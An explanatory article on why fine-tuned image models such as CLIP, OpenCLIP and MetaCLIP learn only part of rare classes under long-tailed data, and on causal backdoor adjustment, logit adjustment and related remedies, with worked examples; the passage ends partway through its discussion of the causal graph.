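# Spurious correlations in fine-tuned models that capture only part of a class, and causal backdoor adjustment as a remedy

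## Fine-tuning, spurious correlation and the backdoor formula

One image classifier may recognise dogs mainly by the head and another mainly by the body. Both do well on ordinary photographs, where head and body usually appear together, but each becomes unreliable when something covers the part it relies on. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pair, produced by adapting two publicly available image models, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, to the same task by the same procedure. Heatmaps of the regions that most influenced the prediction centred on a dog's head for OpenCLIP and on its body for MetaCLIP. OpenCLIP tended to be less confident when the head was covered, and was more confident when the body was covered and the head was visible. The check covers only a few pictures, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't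 show how common it is.

Chen and colleagues call the part of a class that a pre-trained model has captured an incomplete semantic factor. In their account it produces a spurious correlation, meaning an association between input and label that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere. Their remedy is backdoor adjustment, a formula from causal inference for removing the influence of a common cause from observational data. (The term has nothing to do with backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model.)

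### Pre-trained models and fine-tuning

Pre-training produces a foundation model by training a network on a very large and varied dataset before anyone chooses its final task. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller labelled dataset for one task, such as sorting photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight of a network. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes the original weights and trains a small number of parameters, usually added ones. According to *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Vision-Language Backbones for Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2026), the main motive is to reduce the resources fine-tuning requires, since pre-trained networks have grown to billions of parameters. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) sorts the methods into three families. Some insert small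 modules between or inside existing layers, some express the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, and some add learned vectors, called prompts, to the sequence that the network processes.

Chen and colleagues mostly use AdaptFormer, which adds a small trainable branch to the feed-forward layers of a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches. In their notation a frozen layer computes WX, where W is a d × d matrix of weights, and the adapted layer computes

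WX + α(AB)X,

where A has size d × r, B has size r × d, r is much smaller than d, and α sets the strength of the change. With d = 1,000 and r = 10, W has a million entries while A and B together have 20,000. The saving in practice is of a similar order. Chen and colleagues train 0.54 million parameters across three networks, against 85.8 million for methods that update the whole of one such network. The price is that the frozen weights keep whatever gaps pre-training left in them.

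These networks belong to the CLIP family. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the similarity between the vectors of true pairs and lowers it for all mismatched pairs. The trained model can then classify images without labelled examples of the task. A user gives the text encoder the class names, and the model assigns each image to the class whose vector is closest to the image's. In this "zero-shot" mode, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older supervised network, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

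OpenCLIP repeats CLIP's training recipe on public data. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP architectures on up to two billion image-text pairs from the LAION collection. Their model of the same size as OpenAI's largest scored 75.2 per cent on ImageNet, close to CLIP's 75.5, but 71.1 against CLIP's 61.1 on retrieving images to match a caption. The architectures were identical and the training recipes differed mainly in batch size, which changed results by only 0.2 to 0.5 per cent when varied. Cherti and colleagues therefore suspect that the training data explains the difference. They did not isolate its effect by experiment, but the comparison makes it plausible that networks of the same design learn different things from different training images.

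MetaCLIP, the third member, is an open replication of the way OpenAI selected its data. According to *The Benefits of Balance* (2024), MetaCLIP's builders match captions against a list of keywords and resample the pairs to make the keyword frequencies more equal. OpenAI balanced its data more crudely, by capping each of its 500,000 search queries at 20,000 pairs. Even so, *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that class frequencies correlate strongly across large image-text datasets. MetaCLIP's correlate somewhat less than the others', perhaps because of the resampling.

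### Long-tailed data and test distributions

Those frequencies are far from equal in long-tailed data, where a few head classes have many examples and many tail classes have few. Researchers deliberately build benchmarks with this imbalance. ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet, has 1,280 pictures in its largest class and 5 in its smallest. Places365-LT, a collection of scenes, ranges from 4,980 to 5. iNaturalist2018 has 437,500 pictures of living things in 8,142 classes, many of them hard to tell apart. A classifier can score well on such training data while doing poorly on the tail classes, so test sets usually contain the same number of examples from each class.

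The meaning of a test score depends on where the test images come from. An in-distribution test draws them from the same distribution as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test draws them from a different one. For example, ImageNet-Sketch, one of several companion sets to ImageNet, keeps the class names but replaces the photographs with drawings. In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) used a small experiment to show why a model can score differently on the two kinds of test. They coloured handwritten digits so that 90 per cent of the 0s were red and 90 per cent of the 1s were green. A model trained in the ordinary way was over 95 per cent accurate when the test digits followed the same colour rule, but its accuracy fell sharply when they did not.

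The balanced test sets of the long-tailed benchmarks fall between these cases. They change how often each class occurs, but Chen and colleagues make the standard assumption that the distribution of pictures within each class stays the same. If dogs were rare in training, a balanced test contains relatively more dogs, but the same proportion of them have hidden heads, so a model that depends on heads could still do well.

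### Causal graphs and confounders

The causal terms come largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, with no chain of arrows leading back to its starting point. An arrow from one variable to another represents a direct influence. The substantive assumptions are in the missing arrows, each of which means that one variable does not directly affect another.

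Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, uses an example from farming. Farmers fumigate soil to control eelworms and so raise the yield of oats. An investigator wants to know how much fumigation helps, but the farmers insist on choosing which plots to treat, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which is correlated with this year's. If they choose the worst-infested plots, comparing treated and untreated plots will make fumigation look less useful than it is, and collecting more data of the same kind will not remove this bias.

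In its simplest form, the problem is the fork fumigation ← eelworms → yield. The eelworm population is a confounder, a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even where neither affects the other. The path through it is a backdoor path, which is any path between the supposed cause X and the outcome Y that starts with an arrow into X. The simplest is X ← C → Y. Chen and colleagues treat the incomplete semantic factor as C, the images as X and the label as Y.

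Steinmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading feature itself, and they recommend keeping the word for the common cause of the feature and the label. Their example is telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. A bird's build and abilities determine which kind of bird it is, and they also influence where it lives and therefore the background of its photograph. The background thus correlates with the label without causing it. The bird's build and abilities are the confounder, although the looser usage would apply the term to the background.

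### Deriving the backdoor formula

A confounder opens a gap between observing a value of X and bringing it about. Pearl writes the second as do(x), and P(Y | do(X)) is the distribution of Y when X is set from outside, as opposed to merely observed. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), defines the operation through equations. For the fork with an added arrow from X to Y, they are

c = f_C(u_C), x = f_X(c, u_X), y = f_Y(x, c, u_Y),

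where the u terms stand for all other influences and are independent of one another. The intervention do(x₀) deletes the second equation, puts x = x₀ in its place and leaves the other two alone. In the farming case this would mean that the investigator, ignoring the eelworms, decides which plots receive the fumigant.

The formula follows in a few steps. Because of the way the arrows run, the joint distribution before the intervention splits into a factor for each variable given its direct causes:

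P(c, x, y) = P(c) P(x | c) P(y | x, c).

The middle factor describes how X normally comes about. The intervention has abolished that mechanism, so the factor drops out, and the others stay as they were:

P(c, y | do(x)) = P(c) P(y | x, c).

Summing over the values of C gives the backdoor formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c).

Every term on the right concerns ordinary observed frequencies, so an analyst who has recorded C can compute the effect of an intervention without carrying one out. The ordinary conditional probability has almost the same form. By the rules of probability alone,

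P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c | x).

The two expressions differ only in how they weight each stratum, or value of C. The observed association uses P(c | x), how common the value is among cases with this particular x, while the adjusted quantity uses P(c), how common it is overall. If C and X are independent, the two weights are equal and no correction is needed.

Real graphs usually have more than three variables, and the backdoor criterion identifies the sets of variables Z that can take the place of C. It has two conditions:

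1. No variable in Z is a descendant of X, meaning that none can be reached from X by following the arrows forwards.
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that contains an arrow into X.

The name refers to the second condition, since such paths enter X "through the back door", as Pearl puts it. The first condition prevents the adjustment from removing part of the effect itself. For example, adjusting for the eelworms that survive fumigation would hide the benefit of killing eelworms.

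If a path runs through B as a chain (A → B → D) or a fork (A ← B → D), adjusting for B blocks it. If two arrows meet at B (A → B ← D), B is a collider, and the path is already blocked unless the analyst adjusts for B or one of its descendants. Adjusting then creates an association between A and D. In Pearl's example, two coins are flipped independently. Once a witness reports that at least one shows tails, seeing heads on the first means the second must be tails.

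Adjusting for the wrong variable can therefore add bias, as Qin and colleagues stress in their analysis of the coloured digits. They draw two graphs for the effect of a digit's shape on its label. In the first, a hidden rule fixes both colour and label, and adjusting for colour opens a misleading path. In the second, colour and label become linked during training, when the network fits a single representation to shape, colour and label together, and adjusting for colour closes a misleading path. Adjusting for colour is therefore justified only if there is good reason to accept the second graph. If nobody has measured a suitable Z, it is sometimes possible to use front-door adjustment instead, which relies on a variable that carries X's effect to Y.

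### A numerical example

An example with invented figures shows how large the difference can be. Let C, X and Y each take the value 0 or 1, with C = 1 in half of all cases. The probability that X = 1 is 0.9 when C = 1 and 0.1 when C = 0. Y depends strongly on C and only weakly on X. For 1,000 cases in total, each cell below gives the expected number in which Y = 1.

| | X = 1 | X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
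| C = 1 | 405 of 450 (0.90) | 40 of 50 (0.80) |
| C = 0 | 15 of 50 (0.30) | 90 of 450 (0.20) |
| All cases | 420 of 500 (0.84) | 130 of 500 (0.26) |

Someone who records only X and Y sees the bottom row, where the probability of Y = 1 is 0.84 when X = 1 and 0.26 when X = 0, a gap of 0.58. Within either row for C, changing X moves the probability by only 0.10. The gap in the bottom row overstates the effect of X because C = 1 in 90 per cent of the cases with X = 1 but in only 10 per cent of those with X = 0.

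The backdoor formula gives both strata their overall weight of one half:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50

The adjusted gap is 0.10. The other 0.48 came through the backdoor path.

To see the connection with OOD testing, suppose the link between C and X changes in a new setting, so that X = 1 has probability 0.1 when C = 1 and 0.9 when C = 0, while everything else stays the same. The observed probability of Y = 1 becomes 0.36 when X = 1 and 0.74 when X = 0, so a predictor that had learned the old association would now get its direction wrong. The adjusted values are still 0.60 and 0.50. In the original setting, however, a person who sees X = 1 and knows nothing of C should expect Y = 1 with probability 0.84, and a forecast of 0.60 would be worse. Adjustment estimates the effect of intervening on X, and it need not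 improve prediction on data like the training data.

The calculation also needs cases in all four cells of the table. This requirement, called positivity, means that every value of X must be able to occur in every stratum of the confounder. Suppose X = 1 never occurred with C = 0. The 0.30 in the table would have no data behind it, and since the missing probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) distinguishes combinations that are missing by chance, which more data may supply, from combinations that cannot occur, for which the effect in that stratum is undefined. A correct causal graph solves neither problem. An analyst who applies the formula anyway is relying on a model's extrapolation.

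### Background cues and partial cues

In work on image classification, "spurious" describes two kinds of cue. The first lies outside the object. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, give the example of distinguishing sea turtles from tortoises. Most photographs of sea turtles have a blue background, so a network trained only on images and labels will probably rely on that background, whereas a marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell. The second kind of cue is only part of the object, such as a dog's head.

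Steinmann and colleagues propose calling a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the task as intended. By this definition, the correlation between blue water and turtles is spurious, but the one between a dog's head and dogs is not, because the head is part of what a dog is. The broader definition, an association that holds in training but can fail elsewhere, can also cover the dog's head, because the inference from the absence of a head to the absence of a dog breaks down. A visible head remains good evidence of a dog in any setting.

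Liu and colleagues treat the pixels of an image as the cause of the label that a human annotator gives it. Moving a turtle from blue water to sand should therefore not change the label, because the background had no influence on it. Replacing a dog's head with a cat's would at least make the annotator hesitate, because the head does influence the label. A classifier that relies only on the head has found a real cause but missed others.

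Relying on the background and relying on the head also lead to different errors. Reliance on the background can cause mistakes in both directions, since a tortoise photographed against blue may be classified as a sea turtle, and a sea turtle on a beach as a tortoise. Reliance on the head mainly causes the classifier to miss dogs whose heads are out of view. The first problem is fixed by making the classifier depend less on the background, while the second requires it to keep using heads and learn to use bodies as well. A classifier that used only shells, following the biologist's advice about turtles, would no longer depend on the sea but would still miss a turtle whose shell was buried in sand. Covering parts of the animal would reveal that weakness, but exchanging backgrounds between classes would not.

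## Why a fine-tuned model captures only part of a class

Most photographs in a fine-tuning set show the whole animal, so a network that recognises dogs by the head could also learn to use the body. Chen and colleagues argue that it fails to do so because the class is rare in both the pre-training and fine-tuning data. If the pre-training data contained few examples of a class, the network may have learned only some of the class's features. If the fine-tuning data also contains few examples, they do little to teach it the rest, because the features it has already learned separate those examples from the other classes.

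### How a partial feature survives fine-tuning

The lack of pressure follows from the usual training loss. A classifier computes a score, or logit, f_k for every class k and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

Cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, which has size 0.5 when p = 0.5 but only 0.01 when p = 0.99. The derivatives for the wrong classes equal their probabilities, which sum to 1 − p, so they also shrink as p approaches 1. An example that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore has almost no effect on any weight.

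An invented example shows how a fine-tuned model can largely ignore a dog's body. The model scores "dog" as a·h + b·t, where h is the frozen network's response to a head and t is its response to a body, and it scores "not dog" as 0. After pre-training, the response to heads is strong (h = 1) and the response to bodies is weak (t = 0.1). Fine-tuning starts from a = b = 0 and uses only pictures of whole dogs. The gradient for each weight is (p − 1) times the response, where p is the predicted probability of "dog", so a grows ten times as fast as b. When p reaches 0.99, a is 4.55 and b is 0.455, and the body contributes 1 per cent of the score. If the head is then covered, p drops to 0.51. If both responses had been 1 and the model had been trained to the same p, covering the head would have lowered p only to 0.91.

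More training on images of whole dogs hardly helps. Chen and colleagues make ten passes through ImageNet-LT and Places365-LT, where the smallest classes have five images. If the model already gives the correct class a probability of p = 0.99, ten passes over five images produce about the same total gradient on that class's score as one pass over a single image at p = 0.5.

A photograph with a hidden head would do far more, because p is low there and only the body can raise it. Common classes probably include such photographs. If one dog picture in ten hid the head, a class of 100 pictures would almost certainly contain at least one, but a class of five would have a 59% chance of containing none.

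Parameter-efficient fine-tuning makes the gap harder to close because it freezes the original weights. The added parameters could still strengthen the response to bodies, but they learn from the same small gradients. In full fine-tuning, all the weights learn from these small gradients too, so freezing cannot be the only cause.

This is a reason to expect partial features in rare classes, but it isn't evidence that real networks have them. The heatmaps in Chen and colleagues' main comparison cover three images, all from tail classes, so they don't allow a comparison with common classes. Their better evidence is the accuracies for groups of classes.

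### Data imbalance and parameter imbalance

Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways a class can be rare. Data imbalance means unequal class frequencies in the fine-tuning data, which anyone with the data can count. Classes with more than 100 training images are called D-Many, those with 20 to 100 D-Medium, and those with fewer than 20 D-Few. Parameter imbalance means unequal class frequencies in the pre-training data, as reflected in the weights. Outsiders often can't access that data, so they have to infer the frequencies from the model's behaviour.

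For this inference they borrow generalized logit adjustment (GLA), a method that Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Logit Adjustment*, developed for CLIP. Its premise is that a zero-shot model's score for each class contains a bonus equal to the logarithm of the class's frequency in pre-training. The estimate q̂ is the set of frequencies whose removal leaves the fewest errors on labelled data with equal class sizes:

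q̂ = argmin_q error(f_zs − log q), with all q_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k q_k = 1,

where f_zs stands for the zero-shot scores. Chen and colleagues minimise cross-entropy instead of the error rate and use the validation set.

Zhu and colleagues also give a second way to find q, which makes it easier to see what the estimate responds to. They average the zero-shot probabilities over the labelled images of each class and solve for the frequencies that are consistent with those averages. Suppose, to invent some figures, that pictures of cats receive on average a probability of 0.95 for "cat" and 0.05 for "lynx", and pictures of lynxes 0.30 for "cat" and 0.70 for "lynx". The frequencies must then satisfy

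q_cat = 0.95 q_cat + 0.30 q_lynx,

which makes cats six times as common as lynxes. The model calls many lynxes cats but few cats lynxes, and the method attributes this to a surplus of cats in pre-training.

Zhu and colleagues sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes by estimated frequency and split them into thirds. Zero-shot CLIP scored 78.0 per cent on the most frequent third and 57.2 per cent on the least frequent. Chen and colleagues form their groups, P-Many, P-Medium and P-Few, in a similar way. They describe the split as 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the classes, but their group accuracies average to the overall figures only if the groups are about equal in size.

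On Places365-LT, the largest estimated pre-training frequency is 57 to 64 times the smallest, depending on the model. In the fine-tuning data, the ratio is 996. By this measure, parameter imbalance is much milder than data imbalance, but it is harder to correct.

### What logit adjustment corrects

The standard remedy for data imbalance is logit adjustment, which corrects class scores for how frequent each class was in training. Given the standard assumption that the pictures within each class stay the same, Bayes' rule gives

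P_T(y | x) ∝ P_S(y | x) · P_T(y) / P_S(y),

with S for the training data and T for the test data. If all classes are equally common in the test, the correction amounts to subtracting log P_S(y) from each score. One can do this after training or build it into the loss:

L_LA = log [1 + Σ_{y′≠y} (P_S(y′) / P_S(y)) · exp(f_{y′}(x) − f_y(x))].

Without the ratio of class frequencies, this loss is ordinary cross-entropy. For an image from the smallest class of Places365-LT, the ratio for the largest class is 996, so the loss stays high until the model scores the small class far above the largest one. The ratio isn't used at test time, but the model keeps the score margin it learned, which makes up for the small class's rarity.

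Chen and colleagues extended the formula to parameter imbalance by multiplying each ratio by a second ratio, P̂_P(y′) / P̂_P(y), computed from the estimated pre-training frequencies. They call this GLA-Train and retrain the classifier afterwards in a separate stage. If parameter imbalance were like data imbalance, GLA-Train should even out accuracy across the P-groups as ordinary logit adjustment does across the D-groups. The table gives their accuracies for CLIP on Places365-LT, in per cent.

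| | D-Many | D-Medium | D-Few | P-Many | P-Medium | P-Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, minus estimated pre-training frequencies | 40.58 | 39.57 | 46.63 | 61.33 | 39.69 | 22.56 |
| Fine-tuned, minus training frequencies | 50.41 | 52.23 | 52.18 | 67.71 | 49.57 | 37.15 |
| GLA-Train | 51.36 | 52.30 | 50.91 | 67.70 | 49.58 | 37.17 |
| GLA (sum of the scores in the top two rows) | 51.22 | 52.00 | 53.34 | 69.07 | 50.70 | 35.87 |

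With GLA-Train, accuracy differs by at most 1.4 points among the D-groups but is 30.5 points higher for P-Many than for P-Few. Correcting for the training frequencies alone gives the same gap to within 0.03 points, so the second ratio has almost no effect on it. ImageNet-LT shows a similar pattern, with 88.05 per cent for P-Many and 65.32 for P-Few. The full GLA method, which adds the scores of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, has the best overall accuracy on both datasets but does not narrow the gap either.

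Fine-tuning does help the weak classes. The gap shrinks from 38.8 points to 30.6 between the top two rows of the table, and from 29.8 to 22.8 on ImageNet-LT. Fine-tuning also makes models with different pre-training more alike. Before fine-tuning, the accuracies of two CLIP-type models on the same class of Places365-LT differed by 10 to 12 points on average, and afterwards by 3 to 4. Some of the remaining difference may come from pre-training, but two runs from the same starting model would also differ a little, and the comparison doesn't measure by how much.

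The dog example suggests why logit adjustment has so little effect on what pre-training left out. The adjustment changes how high the score must go, but not which features raise it. Suppose "dog" competes with a class 100 times as common. The adjusted loss then drives the score for "dog" to about 9.2 instead of 4.6, but a and b still grow in the ratio of ten to one. The body still contributes 1 per cent of the score, so p is 0.52 with the head covered.

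Chen and colleagues tested the features with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which ignores the trained classifier and labels each image using the labelled images with the most similar features. Its accuracy therefore depends only on the features. Models fine-tuned with cross-entropy, logit adjustment and GLA-Train scored between 71.25 and 71.36 per cent on ImageNet-LT and between 45.85 and 45.93 on Places365-LT. Logit adjustment improved D-Few by 0.3 and 0.8 points on the two datasets and slightly lowered D-Many. They also fine-tuned the network on ImageNet-LT with plain cross-entropy and used logit adjustment only for the classifier. Overall accuracy was 76.80 per cent, against 77.06 with logit adjustment throughout.

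Both tests indicate that logit adjustment works mainly through the classifier. They provide less evidence about parameter imbalance, because the nearest-neighbour scores cover the D-groups but not the P-groups. The account requires P-Few classes to have poorer features, but this is only inferred from the failure of GLA-Train.

### Classes that are rare twice

Chen and colleagues divided the classes of Places365-LT into nine groups by combining the D- and P-groups. Classes in both D-Few and P-Few, which are rare in both datasets, had the lowest accuracy, as expected if each kind of rarity does harm. Switching from cross-entropy to logit adjustment also lowered the accuracy of classes in both P-Few and D-Many. Those classes had many fine-tuning images to make up for weak features, and the adjustment removed the advantage their frequency had given them.

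They then varied how the fine-tuning imbalance related to the pre-training imbalance by discarding images from the full Places365 dataset. In the consistent arrangement, the classes with high estimated pre-training frequency also had the most fine-tuning images. In the reversed arrangement, those classes had the fewest, and in the balanced arrangement, all classes had the same number. Accuracy, averaged over three datasets per arrangement, was 50.80 per cent for consistent, 51.2 for reversed and 53.63 for balanced.

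The order of the consistent and reversed arrangements fits the account, since extra images help most where pre-training left the most to learn. But the difference is only 0.4 points, and with three datasets for each arrangement, it could be chance. Balancing the fine-tuning data added at least 2.4 points. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' claim that parameter imbalance matters more than data imbalance, unless the claim concerns only what remains after logit adjustment.

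### Rare classes or hard classes

All the P-group results depend on class frequencies estimated from CLIP's predictions. If poor performance on a class lowers its estimated frequency, then finding that CLIP performs poorly on P-Few is nearly circular. P-Few might just contain classes that are hard for any model.

The estimate has some protection against this, because it responds to one-sided confusion rather than low accuracy. If the model had given the wrong animal a probability of 0.30 both on pictures of cats and on pictures of lynxes, the estimated frequencies would have been equal, however many pictures it got wrong. But things other than rarity can also make confusion one-sided. CLIP compares images with class names, so an obscure or ambiguous name could lower a class's scores on every image.

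To test whether the P-Few classes were hard to tell apart by sight, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT from random weights, so parameter imbalance from pre-training could not affect it. When they sorted the classes by CLIP's estimated frequencies, the ResNet-50's accuracy showed no downward trend from the frequent classes to the rare ones, whereas fine-tuned CLIP's accuracy did decline. If the P-Few classes had been hard to tell apart, the ResNet-50 should have struggled with them too.

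This makes visual difficulty unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the evidence comes from one network on one dataset. Places365-LT, where the gap is wider, had no such control. The accuracy of a network trained from scratch on long-tailed data also depends heavily on the number of images per class, which could hide a modest effect of difficulty.

The control also doesn't address misleading class names, because the ResNet-50 doesn't use the names. These names might still have an effect after fine-tuning, since the classifier in these experiments starts from CLIP's text vectors for them. OpenCLIP's training data is public, so a more direct check would be to count how often each class appears in the captions and form the P-groups from those counts.

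### The case for light fine-tuning

Frozen weights may preserve the gaps left by pre-training, but training all the weights can harm tail classes. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared full fine-tuning of CLIP with training only a classifier on top of the frozen network, using the logit-adjusted loss. Full fine-tuning did better on head classes but worse on tail classes. Its overall accuracy was also lower, at 72.9 per cent against 73.5 on ImageNet-LT and 46.4 against 48.5 on Places365-LT.

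Training between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the weights gave the best results, even when Shi and colleagues picked the weights arbitrarily. Their method, LIFT, therefore combines parameter-efficient fine-tuning with the logit-adjusted loss. It initialises the classifier with the text vectors of the class names. Shi, Wei and Li (2025) extended the method in *LIFT+* and again found that heavy fine-tuning hurts tail classes.

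Their explanation concerns the assumption behind logit adjustment. Full fine-tuning made the features of different classes almost perpendicular to one another, which helps to separate them. But in the tail classes it also made the features of training images spread differently from those of test images. Shi and colleagues express the mismatch as

ζ(y) = P_S(x | y) / P_T(x | y).

Logit adjustment is correct if ζ(y) = 1. Otherwise, the loss would need a log ζ(y) term in addition to log P_S(y), and a few images are not enough to estimate that term. Light fine-tuning avoids this problem by keeping the two distributions close.

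A mismatch of this kind can also lead a model to learn partial features, regardless of pre-training. Peng, Zhang and Cheung (2025), in *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*, argue that a model with few images of a class tends to learn only some of its subconcepts. For example, all five training pictures of a dog breed might show puppies and no adults. But they also show attention maps in which LIFT misses relevant parts of the image for head, medium and tail classes. These are selected examples, but they suggest that rarity is not the only cause.

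A feature that seems to be missing from a fine-tuned model's output may still exist one layer earlier. In *SciLT*, Chen and Su (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on medical images, which look unlike ordinary photographs. On skin images, CLIP with logit adjustment had a higher average accuracy per class than a small network trained from scratch (72.4 per cent against 65.9), but on chest X-rays its average was lower (20.8 against 24.6). When they attached the classifier to the second-to-last layer instead of the last, accuracy on the rarest X-ray classes rose from 11.3 to 14.2 per cent, though it fell from 35.6 to 32.4 on classes of medium frequency.

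### Attention to the background

Scarce data can also cause a model to learn the background instead of the object. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of speedboats as a tail class. The few training images may all show the boat at sea, and water is easier to learn than the shape of a boat. The paper's illustration shows a model focusing on the fish for tench, a head class, but on the ocean for speedboats.

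One experiment tested whether this happens generally by comparing a model trained on CIFAR100, which has the same number of small images in each of its 100 classes, with a model trained on CIFAR100-LT, its long-tailed version. For each image, a class activation map was computed from both models to show how much each region contributes to the score of a given class. Each map was scaled to a total of 1, and the two models' maps were compared by cosine similarity. They agreed closely for head classes and much less for tail classes.

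Wan and colleagues interpret the disagreement as reliance on background and other shortcuts, assuming that varied, balanced data keeps a model's attention on the object. They acknowledge that confusion between similar classes or noise in training could also lower the similarity. The maps would also disagree if the long-tailed model used only the bow of the boat and the balanced model used the whole boat. The measurement shows that scarcity changes which parts of an image a model uses, but it cannot distinguish reliance on the background from reliance on part of the object. Because both models were trained from scratch, it also shows that unequal fine-tuning data could shift attention without pre-training.

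Their remedy uses the model's maps for head classes to guide its maps for rarer classes. For each training image from a class with fewer than 100 examples, it takes the three head classes to which the model assigns the highest probability and computes a map for each. It averages these maps, giving more weight to smooth, concentrated ones. An extra term in the loss then pulls the map for the correct class towards the average, more strongly for rarer classes. The term applies only late in training, after the model has become reliable on the head classes.

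Wan and colleagues trained seven baselines from scratch on the most imbalanced version of CIFAR100-LT, and the method improved all of them, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Adding it to LIFT raised overall accuracy from 77.1 to 78.4 per cent on ImageNet-LT and from 51.5 to 52.5 per cent on Places365-LT. Accuracy on tail classes rose more, by 2.4 and 2.3 points respectively. On iNaturalist2018, overall accuracy rose by 0.6 points, but tail accuracy fell by 0.7.

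These gains are evidence that guiding attention helps rare classes, but the guided model may still attend to only part of an object. The concentration score is highest when all the evidence lies at one point, so by itself it would favour a dog's head over the entire dog. The smoothness criterion counteracts such extreme concentration, and the method needs both criteria. On ImageNet-LT, using both raised accuracy from a baseline of 54.68 per cent to 55.95, while smoothness alone lowered it to 54.02 and concentration alone to 53.64.

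### Whether the imbalance comes from pre-training or fine-tuning

Hou, Shang and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict Chen and colleagues. In *Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning*, they describe the zero-shot CLIP model as balanced and blame fine-tuning for the bias. They fine-tuned CLIP by lightweight methods in a simulation of federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The simulation had 20 parties with long-tailed data.

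On ImageNet-LT, zero-shot CLIP scored 67.9 per cent on classes with many training images, 66.5 on the medium group and 66.7 on those with few. After fine-tuning with low-rank matrices, it scored 80.9, 65.8 and 52.9. On Places365-LT, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on rare classes from 40.3 to 29.8 per cent and raised it on common classes from 33.4 to 54.5. As the model's predictions moved further from the zero-shot ones during training, its accuracy became more uneven across classes.

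The way each team groups the classes explains much of the conflict. Hou and colleagues group them by frequency in the fine-tuning data, which the zero-shot model has never seen, so every group mixes strong and weak classes. If each group contained one class at 90 per cent accuracy and one at 40, all the groups would average 65 and appear balanced. Chen and colleagues obtained similarly even zero-shot scores of 67.9, 66.3 and 66.0 for their D-groups on ImageNet-LT. The large differences appear only when the classes are ordered by estimated pre-training frequency, as in the drop from 78.0 to 57.2 per cent that Zhu and colleagues found.

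Hou and colleagues also use a balancedness score, which compares the accuracies a_i and a_j of every pair of classes and averages exp(−(a_i − a_j)²/σ), where σ is a fixed scale. The score is 100 per cent if the model is equally accurate on all classes. On CIFAR-100-LT, their own method, which is meant to stay close to the zero-shot level of balance, scored about 28 per cent. The score depends on the choice of σ, but this result is consistent with large differences between individual classes in a model whose group averages are similar.

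The training conditions also differ. Hou and colleagues report that logit adjustment failed to restore the zero-shot balance in their federated setting. Chen and colleagues, with all the data in one place, found that fine-tuning with plain cross-entropy introduced a bias towards classes common in the new data, and that logit adjustment removed most of it, bringing the D-groups nearly level. The gap between P-Many and P-Few existed before fine-tuning and became smaller. Neither team tracked both groupings through the same training run, which would show directly whether one gap opens as the other closes.

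## The causal graph with an incomplete semantic factor as confounder

Weak features for rare classes can explain why a fine-tuned model misses a dog whose head is out of view. This alone doesn't make the head a confounder, because a confounder must influence both variables whose relationship it distorts. Chen and colleagues use a causal graph to claim that the head is a confounder, and their case for backdoor adjustment depends on that claim.

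### The variables and their arrows

The graph has six variables connected by six arrows. X is the images in the imbalanced fine-tuning set. C is the incomplete semantic factor, and U is the "inaccessible" factor, the part of a class that the pre-trained model missed. For OpenCLIP and dogs, C would be the head and U would include the body. D is parameter imbalance. B is a balanced representation of the images, and Y is the predicted label distribution, the probabilities the model gives to the classes.

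| Arrow | Reason given |
|---|---|
| D → C | What a model captures of a class depends on the imbalance in its pre-training |
| C → X | The captured part helps to make up the image |
| U → X | The missed part makes up the rest |
| X → B | A re-balancing method such as logit adjustment extracts B from the images |
| B → Y | The model predicts the label from this representation |
| C → Y | Each model's predictions favour the parts it has captured |

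Chen and colleagues added U to their diagram for rigour, since a factor that is incomplete by definition cannot produce a whole picture. They write the generation of images as

P(X) = Σ P(X | C, U) P(C) P(U),

where the sum runs over the values of both factors. The product P(C) P(U) treats the two factors as independent. Heads and bodies are not, because they belong to the same animal and usually appear together. A variable for the animal itself, with arrows to both parts, would account for this, but the graph has none.

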